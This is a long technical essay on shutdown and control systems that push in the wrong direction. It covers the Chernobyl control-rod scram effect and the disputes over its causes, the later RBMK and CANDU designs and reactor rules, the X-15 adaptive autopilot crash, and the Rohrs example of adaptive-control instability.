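None of the models reproduces the alarms recorded three seconds after operators pressed the shutdown button. Even the lowest peak they calculate exceeds the alarm level of 530 megawatts, so the mismatch is apparently in how soon the power rose. The models are much stronger evidence that the shutdown could first raise power than of how soon or how much it did.

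The initial fall in reactivity is hard to reconcile with the commission's statement that, at a margin of 7 rods, a shutdown added reactivity throughout its first eight seconds. Yet the commission's report also includes evidence for the fall. A recorder connected to detectors outside the core registered a small drop in power before the increase. The formula above also predicts a fall if power is initially higher in the upper part of the core, as it was that night. The two accounts may have used different starting power distributions. If the fall was real, the shutdown would briefly have seemed to be working to an operator watching the total power.

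The two Soviet reports also differ on whether any model fits the alarms. The commission favoured an earlier calculation by the operation institute, in which power rose about 30-fold, and wrote that the calculation's results did not contradict the signals recorded during the last nine seconds. The working group found no model that matched those signals.

Small errors in the starting state have large effects. In the calculation that the commission favoured, when the initial power density was varied within a range of 20%, the total power after 6.5 seconds ranged from 31 to 64 times its initial value, and the number of fuel assemblies that reached a critical temperature ranged from 5 to 40. The starting data were also 70 seconds old when the operator pressed the button, and the flow of water into the system had changed in the meantime.

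D'Angelo (1997) repeated the Soviet simulation with CRONOS, a French three-dimensional code, starting from a power distribution similar to the one recorded about two minutes before the accident. D'Angelo confirmed its first seconds but could not explain the signals of excessive power. Because the same problem arose with an independent code, a programming fault in the Soviet models is an unlikely explanation. Either the core was in a different state from the one recorded, or something else added reactivity.

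The reactor's design institute argued for an additional cause. Its calculations confirmed that power shifted downwards, but they showed local surges too small to damage the fuel. It suggested disturbances such as steam entering the core from below or pumps failing because their water was close to boiling. The institute had designed the rods, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The commission replied that four years of investigation had produced no quantitative evidence for such a disturbance, and the pumps' designers had found that the pumps kept supplying water steadily even as power ran away. But the commission's own scenario relied on partial calculations, because it had no complete model of the accident.

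Critics also dispute the state of the water. The IAEA's 1992 report states that water may have entered the core barely below its boiling point, so that steam formed near the bottom. A critic writing in Nuclear Engineering International called it an error to think that high coolant flow had brought the water closer to boiling and caused it to boil at the bottom of the core. The critic had already objected to this idea in a 1987 letter to the IAEA's director general.

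More recent reconstructions support the rod explanation. *Assessment of Contributions by Void Reactivity Coefficient and End Effect* (2016), a Ukrainian study, modelled the accident's first phase and the hours before it, and found that inserting the rods played a decisive role. Krayushkin and Davydova (2018), in *Thirty Years after the Chernobyl Accident*, used a new version of the Kurchatov Institute's reactor code and also regard the positive scram effect as the trigger. Their work is not a fully independent check, because Krayushkin was on the committee that approved the working group's report in 1991.

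Whether the shutdown was a reversal in the strict sense depends on what would have happened without it. If the commission is right that the reactor was steady, pressing the button turned a dangerous state into a destructive one. If the design institute is right that some other disturbance had begun, power might have surged anyway, and the rods made the surge earlier or larger. Either way, the rods increased the risk during the seconds that mattered. But leaving the button alone would not have made the reactor safe. The commission thought that from about 00:30 the emergency system probably could not have been used without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

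### The warning of 1983

Engineers had measured the effect in November and December 1983, more than two years before the accident, during the first start-ups of Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4 itself. The start-up teams proposed remedies, including a rod design without the lower column of water and a limit on withdrawing rods completely.

The Kurchatov Institute described the danger in a letter that year. In its example, a reactor falls to half power after losing a turbine, which shrinks its margin and distorts its vertical power distribution. A shutdown in that state could add reactivity, and the institute expected closer analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. It asked for new rods, an analysis of abnormal conditions using the rods' measured properties, and an immediate limit on the number of fully withdrawn rods until this work was complete.

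In February 1984 the chief designer told the other organisations and all RBMK plants that it intended to allow no more than 150 rods to be fully withdrawn and to require the others to be at least half a metre into the core. This limit would have been a weak safeguard, because by simple proportion 61 rods at half a metre amount to only about four full rods. The commission estimated that it would have allowed an ORM of 3 to 5. Each of the 61 rods would still have had 0.75 metres of water under its displacer. Even so, the limit was never added to the operating procedures. The IAEA's advisers reported a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

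Some of the remedies predated the measurements. The draft design of 1965 had absorbers and displacers 7 metres long, the full height of the core. Later versions shortened the absorber to 6 metres and then to 5, and reduced the number of rods reserved for emergencies from 68 to about 20. In February 1977 the chief designer proposed that the short rods enter from below whenever the emergency system acted, which would have put an absorber where the displacers were removing one. Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl 4, never adopted this. The commission describes the proposal as a remedy for the rods' positive effect, which is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that nobody had foreseen the effect at the design stage.

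The designers may have given full shutdowns little attention because they hoped to use them rarely. They wrote in their technical documents that a plant supplying much of a region's electricity should not stop abruptly. The system would drop all the rods only if the plant lost all power, and in other emergencies it would lower the reactor's output in a controlled way. The commission objected that the designers had judged the emergency system by its usefulness to the grid, even though its function was nuclear safety.

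### How the blame shifted

On 1 May 1986, days after the accident, V. P. Volkov, who led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, told the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the design of the core and rods had caused it, not the operators' actions. Volkov wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. At the end of that month, a group of experts from the power ministry also listed the faulty rods among the causes. But a scientific council met twice in June and attributed the accident entirely to staff errors. Aleksandrov chaired both meetings, though his own institute had provided the reactor's scientific leadership.

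In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts presented the official account of the accident. They blamed "an extremely improbable combination of violations" of instructions and did not mention the defect in the rods. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), prepared jointly with those experts, largely adopted this account. The IAEA's advisers found it plausible and did not look for alternatives, but they warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

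Western analysts then struggled to reproduce the power surge. The fuel at the top and bottom of the core, where most of the power was produced, had burned less than the fuel in the middle. This made the void effect weaker than the published account required, so the analysts looked for another source of reactivity and identified the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987. Meanwhile, the Kurchatov Institute had compared 13 scenarios, including sabotage, hydrogen explosions and pump failure, with the recorded data. It found that all of them contradicted the data except the one involving the displacers.

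The IAEA's 1992 report moved the emphasis to the design and the organisations behind it, and withdrew several accusations against the operators. No rule had forbidden running all eight pumps, though the flow in some of them was too high. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling system, and the disconnection had no effect on the accident. Psychologists who studied the staff found them neither better nor worse than those at other Soviet nuclear plants, which also counts against explaining the accident by exceptional recklessness.

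The advisers called the reactivity added by the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but wrote that it might never be known for certain whether it was the final step in causing the accident. They thought the answer made little difference to their judgement, because the defect could have caused such an accident and the responsible organisations had known about it but had not removed it. That is a reasonable standard for judging the design, although it leaves open how much the rods and the steam each contributed.

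The IAEA still stood by the general conclusions of its 1986 report. Its advisers continued to criticise the operators for running the reactor below the permitted ORM and for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power.

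## Reactors that keep positive void feedback but shut down reliably

Investigators never settled how much the steam and the rods each contributed to the Chernobyl accident. Two kinds of reactor that kept a positive void coefficient afterwards help to separate the two effects. One is the RBMK, whose core and rods Soviet engineers changed. The other is the Canadian CANDU, in which a loss of coolant also speeds up the chain reaction, but two separate systems can stop it.

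### What engineers changed in the RBMK

The table lists the main changes, as reported by the IAEA and the World Nuclear Association. The last column shows whether each change altered the steam feedback, the direction of the shutdown's effect or its speed.

| Change | Before | After | What it altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added absorbers in the core | 1 in Chernobyl 4 | 80–90 | Feedback |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2% | 2.4% | Feedback |
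| ORM in steady operation | 26–30 rods | 43–48 rods | Feedback and direction |
| Water below a withdrawn rod's displacer | 1.25 m | None | Direction |
| Time to insert the ordinary rods | 18 s | 12 s | Speed |
| Separate fast system | None | 24 rods, over 2 beta in under 2.5 s | Speed and direction |

The extra absorbers capture neutrons that would otherwise split uranium, so the reactor needs richer fuel to keep running. Keeping more rods in the core also weakens the steam feedback and leaves fewer rods starting from the top with water beneath them. The ORM at which operators had to shut down rose from 15 rods to 30. As a stopgap, plants could keep the old rods inserted far enough to remove the water beneath them.

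The fast system's rods move through gas, and only a thin film of water cools the channel wall. With no column of water in the channel, the rods enter the core faster and avoid the wrong-way effect that the old rods caused by pushing water out. The start-up teams that measured this effect in 1983 had already proposed film cooling.

Operators are also no longer allowed to run an RBMK steadily below 700 megawatts. They now need two keys to bypass the emergency system, and a display in the control room shows the ORM.

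### What the changes achieved

According to the World Nuclear Association, the added absorbers and higher ORM cut the void effect from as high as about +5 beta to about +1 beta. The fast system removes more than twice that much reactivity in under 2.5 seconds, whereas the old rods removed less than 1 beta in six seconds at an ORM of 15.

Neither part of this repair would have been enough by itself. The fast shutdown system could have removed only 2 beta of reactivity in the old core, where steam could add 5. In the new core, steam would have amplified a power surge much less, but a control rod of the old design would still have added reactivity at the bottom of the core when inserted from its fully withdrawn position.

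The scalar model gives a rough estimate of how much insertion speed matters. At a growth rate of 1.5 per second, the old 18-second insertion left a recoverable region 1/27 as large as an instant response would. The fraction is 1/18 for a 12-second insertion and about 1/4 for a 2.5-second one. At equal strength, the 12-second drives therefore make the recoverable region 1.5 times as large as the old drives did, and the 2.5-second system makes it about seven times as large.

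The weaker steam effect probably also made the fast power coefficient negative again. Linear interpolation between the Soviet measurements gives a coefficient of about −0.0003 beta per megawatt for a void effect of +1 beta. A rise of 100 megawatts would then remove 0.03 beta, even though steam alone still adds reactivity. This estimate ignores the change of fuel and holds only above half power.

Abagyan's working group ran its three computer models again with the modified reactor's parameters. The models' estimates of the original surge had differed by a factor of more than 20, but in all three the modified reactor shut down quickly enough. Because the group changed all the parameters together, it is impossible to tell from this result which repair mattered most.

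The IAEA's advisers did not verify the changes themselves, and in their 1992 report they repeatedly write that they had "been told" of them. Tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988 are firmer evidence, since they confirmed the fast system's speed and strength in working plants. *RBMK Neutron-Physical Characteristics and Nuclear Safety* (Alimov, Balovnev and colleagues, 2018) calculated the properties of more than 6,000 actual core states from 2015 to 2017, simulated shutdowns, and concluded that the systems were strong and fast enough. But its authors work for the institute that designed the reactor, and the core states were all at full power, whereas Chernobyl 4 was at about 6%.

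The repaired feedback also depends on how the plants use their fuel. The IAEA's advisers warned that the benefit of richer fuel would last only if operators did not burn it for longer than before. High burnup had already undone the benefit of the earlier increase to 2% enrichment.

Engineers later had to cut away some of the graphite in ageing cores, and Alimov and colleagues found that this repair unintentionally lowered the void coefficient. With less graphite, the water does more to slow neutrons, which sustains the reaction, so losing water weakens this effect more. The researchers also found that plants could then remove some or all of the added absorbers without making the reactor less safe. Plants can therefore trade the gain in stability for better use of fuel, which makes it important to keep measuring the coefficient.

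### Two ways to stop a CANDU

A CANDU reactor uses separate supplies of heavy water, which absorbs few neutrons, as a moderator to slow neutrons and as a coolant for the fuel. Hot coolant flows at high pressure through several hundred fuel channels, and the cool moderator surrounds them at low pressure. If the coolant boils away, the moderator stays in place and the reaction speeds up. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission acknowledges this in *Positive Void Coefficient of Reactivity and CANDUs* (2015) and says designers have known about it from the beginning.

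The worst case is a large break in a coolant pipe. Notes from the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994), record a presentation by Victor Snell on CANDU 3, a smaller version of the design. Snell put the time available for shutdown in that case at about two seconds. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission says that either of two systems can act within two seconds:

- Springs and gravity drive neutron-absorbing rods into the core. *Chapter 5 Safety Systems*, a teaching text, gives their number as 26 or 28.
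- A separate system injects a liquid containing gadolinium, a strong neutron absorber, into the moderator.

These figures show how different the task was for the original RBMK, whose rods needed 18 seconds, but they are too round to show how much time is left over.

Both systems act in the moderator. A rod that displaces heavy water helps the shutdown, because heavy water slows neutrons and absorbs very few. The original RBMK rods displaced ordinary water, which was absorbing neutrons, so the displacement opposed the shutdown.

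Earlier CANDUs stopped the reaction by draining the moderator from the core. According to *Chapter 5 Safety Systems*, Canadian designers had lost confidence in rods after an accident at NRX, a research reactor. Draining was very reliable and could hardly have increased reactivity, because the reaction cannot continue without a moderator. But it was slower than dropping rods, especially in large cores, and the water it removed from around the fuel channels could have been useful in an emergency. An action that reliably reduces reactivity can still make another part of an accident worse.

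### Why separation matters

The RBMK used the same set of rods to control power, even it out across the core and shut the reactor down. Staff could reassign a rod from emergency duty to manual control during operation. Withdrawing rods to offset xenon therefore weakened the shutdown and also strengthened the steam feedback. The IAEA's advisers called this possible conflict between control and shutdown an undesirable feature that made the plant unduly reliant on its operators.

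According to the Canadian Nuclear FAQ, a CANDU's emergency systems have no part in normal operation. An operator struggling with xenon therefore has no reason to use up the emergency rods. The emergency systems start automatically, and the safety case does not rely on an operator's help. According to *CANDU Safety* (2001), a set of lecture slides, the rod system has its own detectors inside the core and does not share them with the control system or the second shutdown system.

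Independence makes a large difference to reliability. If each of the two systems fails once in a thousand demands and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million demands. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 90,000 demands, or eleven times as often.

Two shutdown systems of the same design would give little protection against a reversal, because both would add reactivity when they should remove it. Almost all the rods that entered Chernobyl 4's core from above had the same flaw. Rods and injected liquid are much less likely to share a flaw.

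A shutdown system must keep the reactor shut down as well as act quickly. *CANDU Safety* gives an example in which a pipe breaks inside the core and coolant spills into the moderator. After 15 minutes, the loss of coolant has added 13.3 mk (thousandths) of reactivity, the displacement of moderator containing dissolved absorber has added 10.5 mk, and the change in fuel temperature has added 4.1 mk. Smaller effects reduce the total that the shutdown system must overcome to 23.3 mk. A system designed to offset only the loss of coolant would cover little more than half of that total.

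With a beta like the RBMK's, 13.3 mk would be 2 to 2.7 beta, roughly half the void effect of the old RBMK. Comparing the two reactors therefore does not perfectly isolate the effect of the shutdown system. *C6 Technical Summary*, a description of the CANDU 6, also says that prompt neutrons live relatively long in a CANDU, which slows changes in power. Graphite reactors share this property, so it does not explain why the CANDU is easier to stop.

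The CANDU suggests that positive void feedback alone did not make Chernobyl's reactor unacceptable. The feedback determined how quickly and strongly a shutdown had to act, but the RBMK's rods were too slow and could at first increase reactivity.

### The case against relying on shutdown

Critics think designers should have removed the feedback. The Clean Air Alliance, a campaign group, points out that a loss of coolant in a CANDU can also cause a power surge. Greenpeace called the feedback "the Achilles heel of Candu" after obtaining an internal document from the Canadian regulator. Electricity Forum's *Reactor design puts safety into question* reports that the regulator's staff admitted in the document that they had underestimated by 50% a number used to measure the effect.

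Greg Rzentkowski, of the regulator, replied that the shutdown systems would stop the reaction before the fuel overheated, even in a severe loss of coolant. He may well be right, but the error affects the strongest part of the safety case, because both systems have to overcome the same void effect. If engineers underestimate that effect, they may make both systems too weak, even if the rods and the liquid work independently.

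Gerry Frappier, an official at the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, also said that core damage would soon stop the reaction even if both shutdown systems failed, because the reaction depends on a very precise arrangement of the core. His argument concerns danger to the public; the reactor itself might still be wrecked. In the RBMK, damage at first sped up the reaction, because burst channels let more water turn to steam.

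The Commission also cites more than 35 years of safe operation. This record is weak evidence about large pipe breaks, which the Commission considers unlikely.

CANDU's designers later tried to remove the positive feedback. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, a witness said that a later design, the ACR, would have a negative coefficient. The witness said this would increase safety but would not make the ACR any safer than the CANDU 6. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different standards, for instance a larger safety margin for the first and passing the regulator's tests for the second.

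### What the rules require

The Soviet rules of 1974 allowed a positive power coefficient, although Article 3.2.2 called it desirable that the coefficient should never be positive. If it could be positive, the design had to guarantee safety in steady operation, during changes and in emergencies, and this had to be "explicitly proved". Other articles required the emergency system to stop the reaction quickly and reliably, even with one of its most effective rods out of action.

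As written, these rules would have excluded both of the RBMK's flaws. The designers neither prevented a positive coefficient nor provided the proof. They were also supposed to list every departure from the rules and have the nuclear safety regulator approve it. Their safety report listed none, and the regulator approved it in 1975. Until 1984 this regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Shteynberg's commission noted that because there were officially no violations, nobody developed measures to compensate for them.

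In the United States, General Design Criterion 11 (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A) requires that the net effect of a reactor's prompt natural feedback tend to counteract a rapid increase in reactivity when the reactor is producing power. A reactor with a positive void coefficient can still meet this criterion if the negative feedback from hotter fuel outweighs the positive feedback from steam. By the Soviet measurements, an RBMK with many added absorbers would have met the criterion above half power, while one with the largest void effect would have narrowly failed.

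A negative void coefficient begins to protect the reactor before any detector or control rod has to work. But it helps only when steam increases. If steam collapses back into water, the same coefficient adds reactivity. The reactor still needs a shutdown system for that case and for others, such as a faulty control rod.

A newer American licensing route, Part 53, puts more weight on results. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, it took effect in April 2026 and replaces the older design criteria with safety objectives that suit any technology. Under eCFR's *§ 53.440 Design requirements*, a reactor must be able to become and stay subcritical, meaning that the chain reaction dies away. It must have this ability in normal operation and after any event considered in the licence. The section does not prescribe the sign of the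 feedback.

In comments on the draft, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, critics of this wording objected that the older criterion required only "reliably controlling reactivity" and that nobody had justified a stricter standard. The stricter wording remained despite these objections.

The requirement still specifies only the reactor's final state, not how the reactor reaches it. An RBMK that survived its initial surge would also have become subcritical once its rods were deep enough. Another paragraph of the same section addresses this weakness indirectly by requiring applicants to show that safety features work across the full range of conditions in the plant's lifetime. For an RBMK, that would have meant testing or analysing a shutdown with old fuel, low power and almost every rod withdrawn.

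In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed making departures from the older criteria easier as well. Applicants would justify them in the licence application instead of needing a separate exemption. The Commission says its review of the justification would not change. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

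International standards are closer to the CANDU's approach to shutdown than to the RBMK's. The IAEA's design requirements, revised in 2016, call for at least two independent shutdown systems that work in different ways. The modified RBMK has a second set of rods, but both sets move solid absorbers into the core, so they are more alike than the CANDU's rods and liquid.

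## Adaptive controllers that push harder in the wrong direction: the X-15 crash and the Rohrs example

The RBMK's rods reversed their effect because xenon, and the operators' response to it, had brought the core into a dangerous state. An adaptive controller, which changes its own parameters during operation, can bring itself into such a state. Many adaptive controllers raise their gain when an error persists. In the scalar model this is harmless if b is positive. But real equipment responds with a lag, and a correction that arrives late enough pushes in the wrong direction, with more force if the gain is higher.

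### How the X-15's autopilot set its gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 14 kilometres, and it could climb above 100 kilometres. In dense air a small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply, but near the top of a high flight the same movement did almost nothing. In the model's terms, b varied so much during a single flight that no one value of k suited all of it.

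On two of the three X-15s, pilots selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had a Honeywell autopilot, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop was on the verge of oscillating, then tried to hold it there. A filter picked out movements near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate. Motors turned the gain down if these movements exceeded a preset size, and up otherwise.

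Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the method can set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and frequent pilot inputs produce some movement at the critical frequency, which makes the gain fall too far. Large, slow commands can saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, which lets the gain rise too far. The loop then becomes unstable, and the oscillation grows until the tail surfaces are moving as fast as their hydraulics allow.

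The first error was usually harmless, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. The second error had made the X-15-3 briefly uncontrollable in roll on two earlier flights. Pilots still preferred the MH-96 for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped the aircraft's swings earlier during re-entry. On other flights, they rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

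Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight, which had a full schedule of experiments. The times below come from Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a set of NASA slides.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15-3 |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor starts to disturb the electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings as planned, but too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
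| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to the left-hand stick, which controls the thrusters directly |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The spin ends in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to oscillate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Both of the MH-96's errors occurred on this flight. The electrical noise first drove the gain down. This would have mattered little in dense air, but the gain also controlled the small thrusters that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for its tail. The designers had assumed that high gain meant thin air, so the automatic thrusters came on when the average gain rose above 90% and went off when it fell below 60%. The noise therefore kept them off for most of the flight outside the atmosphere. The MH-96 lowered its gain to protect against instability, but here that switched off the automatic controls Adams most needed,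 and no instrument showed him that they were off.

Engineers had seen a milder version of this during development, when sharp stick movements lowered the gain and disengaged the thrusters. They added a filter to block slow signals and changed the switching rule. Such a filter would have done little to block higher-frequency electrical noise.

According to Thompson and Welsh, the gain rose to its maximum during the spin because large commands and fast rotation masked the signals that would normally have lowered it. The aircraft then fell into thicker air, where the tail became effective again. With both k and b now large, the loop went unstable. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, so one full cycle took about a second and a half. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. He died in the break-up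 or when the wreckage hit the ground.

### Did the pilot steer the wrong way?

The X-15's pilot probably steered the wrong way before the spin. Thompson and Welsh write that he "apparently misinterpreted the display" and kept turning the nose until it pointed 90 degrees away from the flight path. The automatic thrusters would have resisted this turn if they had been on.

Barshi and colleagues offer an explanation involving the main attitude instrument, which had a normal mode and a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. Adams had selected the precision mode, but the evidence suggests that after changing sticks he reacted to the instrument as if it were in the normal mode. If so, the stick had its usual effect on the aircraft, but he based his corrections on the wrong quantity, so even careful corrections could make an error worse.

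The original accident board speculated that disorientation had contributed to the crash. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that it had affected Adams during the climb or the planned manoeuvres, but their finding does not cover the minute before the spin. The people on the ground could not have corrected a mistaken heading either. A minute before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller told him that his heading was "going in the right direction". Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended putting a heading indicator in the control room.

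### How much to blame on adaptation

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. Its adaptive gain also oscillated.

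The resemblance is striking, but it depends on the assumed fault. In the simulation, the nose drifts because one side of the tail has weakened. NASA's accounts attribute the real drift to the wing-rocking manoeuvre and the misread display, and describe the electrical fault as acting through the gain and the thrusters. The simulation replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller, which could not misread a display. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams had recovered from his before the oscillation began. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript and wrote that no recorded flight data were available, though Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the tail position and the pitch gain.

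Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 in simulation with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight despite the same fault. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated fault is not enough evidence for that claim. The new controller's adjustment rule uses the sign of the tail's effectiveness and an upper bound on the parameters it adjusts, so the designers have to know both. Its stability proof relies on a linear approximation around the planned path, which gives little assurance about an aircraft in a spin. The later version of the study, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and examines how the controller "might have led to" the instability.

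NASA returned to the accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), partly to settle open questions about the adaptive system. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), focuses on failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and how these affected the pilot's decisions. According to slides by the same researchers, the underlying cause was management's failure to require environmental testing of the experiment that arced. The more immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the malfunctions. The MH-96's gain control and its known tendency to oscillate were among the contributing factors. The slides also conclude that the aircraft could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted the mission when the faults appeared.

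Thompson and Welsh had reached a similar conclusion long before. They wrote that the loss could not be blamed on adaptation alone, but that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved" because it was supposed to work despite such complications. That seems right, since adaptation helped to remove the thrusters before the spin and drove the tail afterwards, but an electrical fault, a confusing display and poor monitoring on the ground were also involved.

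It is less clear whether the final oscillation was a reversal. NASA wrote in 1971 that the saturated tail left the aircraft without damping, so motions left over from the spin persisted until they broke it apart. By that account, the autopilot failed to help. Thompson and Welsh, and later Barshi and colleagues, wrote that the tail's movements drove the destructive motion, which would make it a reversal. Barshi and colleagues add that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. But the aircraft was in an inverted dive at more than four times the speed of sound and might have been lost anyway.

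### A correction that arrives half a cycle late

A mathematical example isolates what adaptation can do without a confused pilot or a faulty experiment. It comes from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The plant, as engineers call the system under control, turns an input u into an output x:

x = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] · u

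Here s stands for taking a rate of change. The first factor is the scalar model with a = −1 and b = 2. The second is an additional fast response that a designer might leave out of the model. It passes slow signals almost unchanged but delays and weakens fast ones. A designer who knew only the first factor would expect every positive gain to be safe, because kb would always exceed a.

Replacing s with jω gives the response to a sine wave of frequency ω.

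| Frequency (radians per second) | Lag without the second factor | Lag of the full plant | Size of output for an input of size 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45° | 52° | 1.4 |
| 8 | 83° | 138° | 0.20 |
| 16.1 | 86° | 180° | 0.059 |
| 30 | 88° | 215° | 0.014 |

At 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second, the output lags the input by half a cycle, so it peaks when the input is lowest. The controller's rule, u = −kx, reverses the sign again, so the correction arrives in step with the original wave and reinforces it. Each trip around the loop multiplies the wave by 0.0587k. The wave dies out if the gain k is below about 17 and grows if it is above that.

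The standard stability test gives the same limit. With feedback, the behaviour of the loop depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

For positive k, all disturbances die out only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, so k must be less than 17.03. At k = 25, an oscillation grows nearly fourfold every second. The plant would settle without any control, so this instability is a reversal in the strict sense.

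Nothing in the plant has changed sign, and the same feedback still opposes slow disturbances while it amplifies fast ones. A test with slow signals would therefore confirm that the control direction was correct. A low gain is safe even at 16.1 radians per second, because the plant greatly weakens signals at that frequency.

### How adaptation finds the limit

The adaptive controller in the example compares the output with that of a reference model, 3/(s + 3), which represents the desired behaviour. It adjusts one gain on the output and another on the command. The feedback gain is easiest to follow in a run where the command is zero and a constant disturbance of 3 is added to the output. The adjustment rule then reduces to

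dk/dt = x²

where x now includes the disturbance. A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. If it changes slowly compared with the plant, x settles at 3/(1 + 2k), which gets smaller as k rises but never reaches zero. The two formulas give the following course, starting from the initial gain that Rohrs and colleagues used.

| Time | Feedback gain k | Remaining error x |
| --- | --- | --- |
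| 0 s | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 10 s | 3.6 | 0.37 |
| 100 s | 8.3 | 0.17 |
| 400 s | 13.4 | 0.11 |
| 800 s | 17.0 | 0.09 |

Anyone monitoring the error would see it fall for about 13 minutes, to a fifteenth of its starting value, just before the loop became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulation, where the output stayed settled for a long time while the gain slowly increased.

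An oscillating disturbance has the same effect, even at a frequency where the feedback does not reinforce it. In another run, the command was constant and the disturbance was 0.5·sin(8t). The rule multiplies the output by the error, and both then contain a wave of the same frequency. The product of two such waves generally has a nonzero average, so the gain drifts, and in this run it drifted until the loop became unstable. Weaker disturbances only delay the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples the time.

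The system becomes unstable sooner when the command oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. In that run, instability began while both gains were still at values that would have been safe if fixed. The adjustment rule adds its own growing response to the oscillation, and the plant's half-cycle lag makes that response reinforce the oscillation. A slightly larger command at 8 radians per second caused no instability. So while the controller is still adjusting the gain, keeping it below 17 does not always prevent instability.

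### Objections and repairs

Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1983 that existing adaptive controllers were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 journal version, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues under the same title, is milder and accepts such controllers where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

Karl Johan Åström, who co-wrote the textbook on feedback, gave a different diagnosis in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. He argued that a constant command contains too little information to determine two gains. In the example, the output settles at the commanded value whenever the command gain equals the feedback gain k plus 0.5. Feedback and command gains of 1 and 1.5 therefore give the same steady output as gains of 10 and 10.5, and a disturbance can move the gains along this line without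 causing much visible error. Gains of 18 and 18.5 also satisfy the equation, but they make the loop unstable.

Åström proposed including slow variations in the command that are strong enough to determine both gains, or switching adaptation off when the data are uninformative. He compared this to the rule against fitting a model to bad data. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such variations could help, but warned that they might protect only against very small disturbances or modelling errors.

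Bar-Kana (1990), in *Rohrs examples and robustness of simple adaptive control*, argued that neglected dynamics don't necessarily cause the instability. The simple adaptive controllers in that study stayed stable within the same gain limits as fixed ones. This fits the runs in which the gain drifted past 17, where adaptation only carried the controller to an existing limit, but not the run with the fast command, which failed inside the limits.

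Engineers have since changed the adjustment rules. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* lists several methods. Three of them are easy to try on the run with the constant disturbance. A leak continually pulls the gain back towards zero. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small. Projection keeps the gain within a fixed bound. The settings in the table are arbitrary.

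| Change to the rule | Final gain | Remaining error | Disturbance that would still push the gain past 17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak: dk/dt = x² − 0.1k | 2.5 | 0.5 | About 46 |
| Dead zone: no change if x is below 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | About 18 |
| Projection: k may not exceed 10 | 10 | 0.14 | None |

All three stop the drift but leave a larger error than the original rule had just before it failed. The leak and the dead zone work only for disturbances below a certain size, so a designer needs to know how large disturbances can be. Projection avoids this but requires a safe bound on the gain, which depends on the dynamics the designer left out. Rohrs and colleagues also simulated a plant whose neglected part was 100/(s² + 8s + 100). If the rest of the plant is the same, the limit on the gain is only about 4.4, so a bound of 10 would not protect it.

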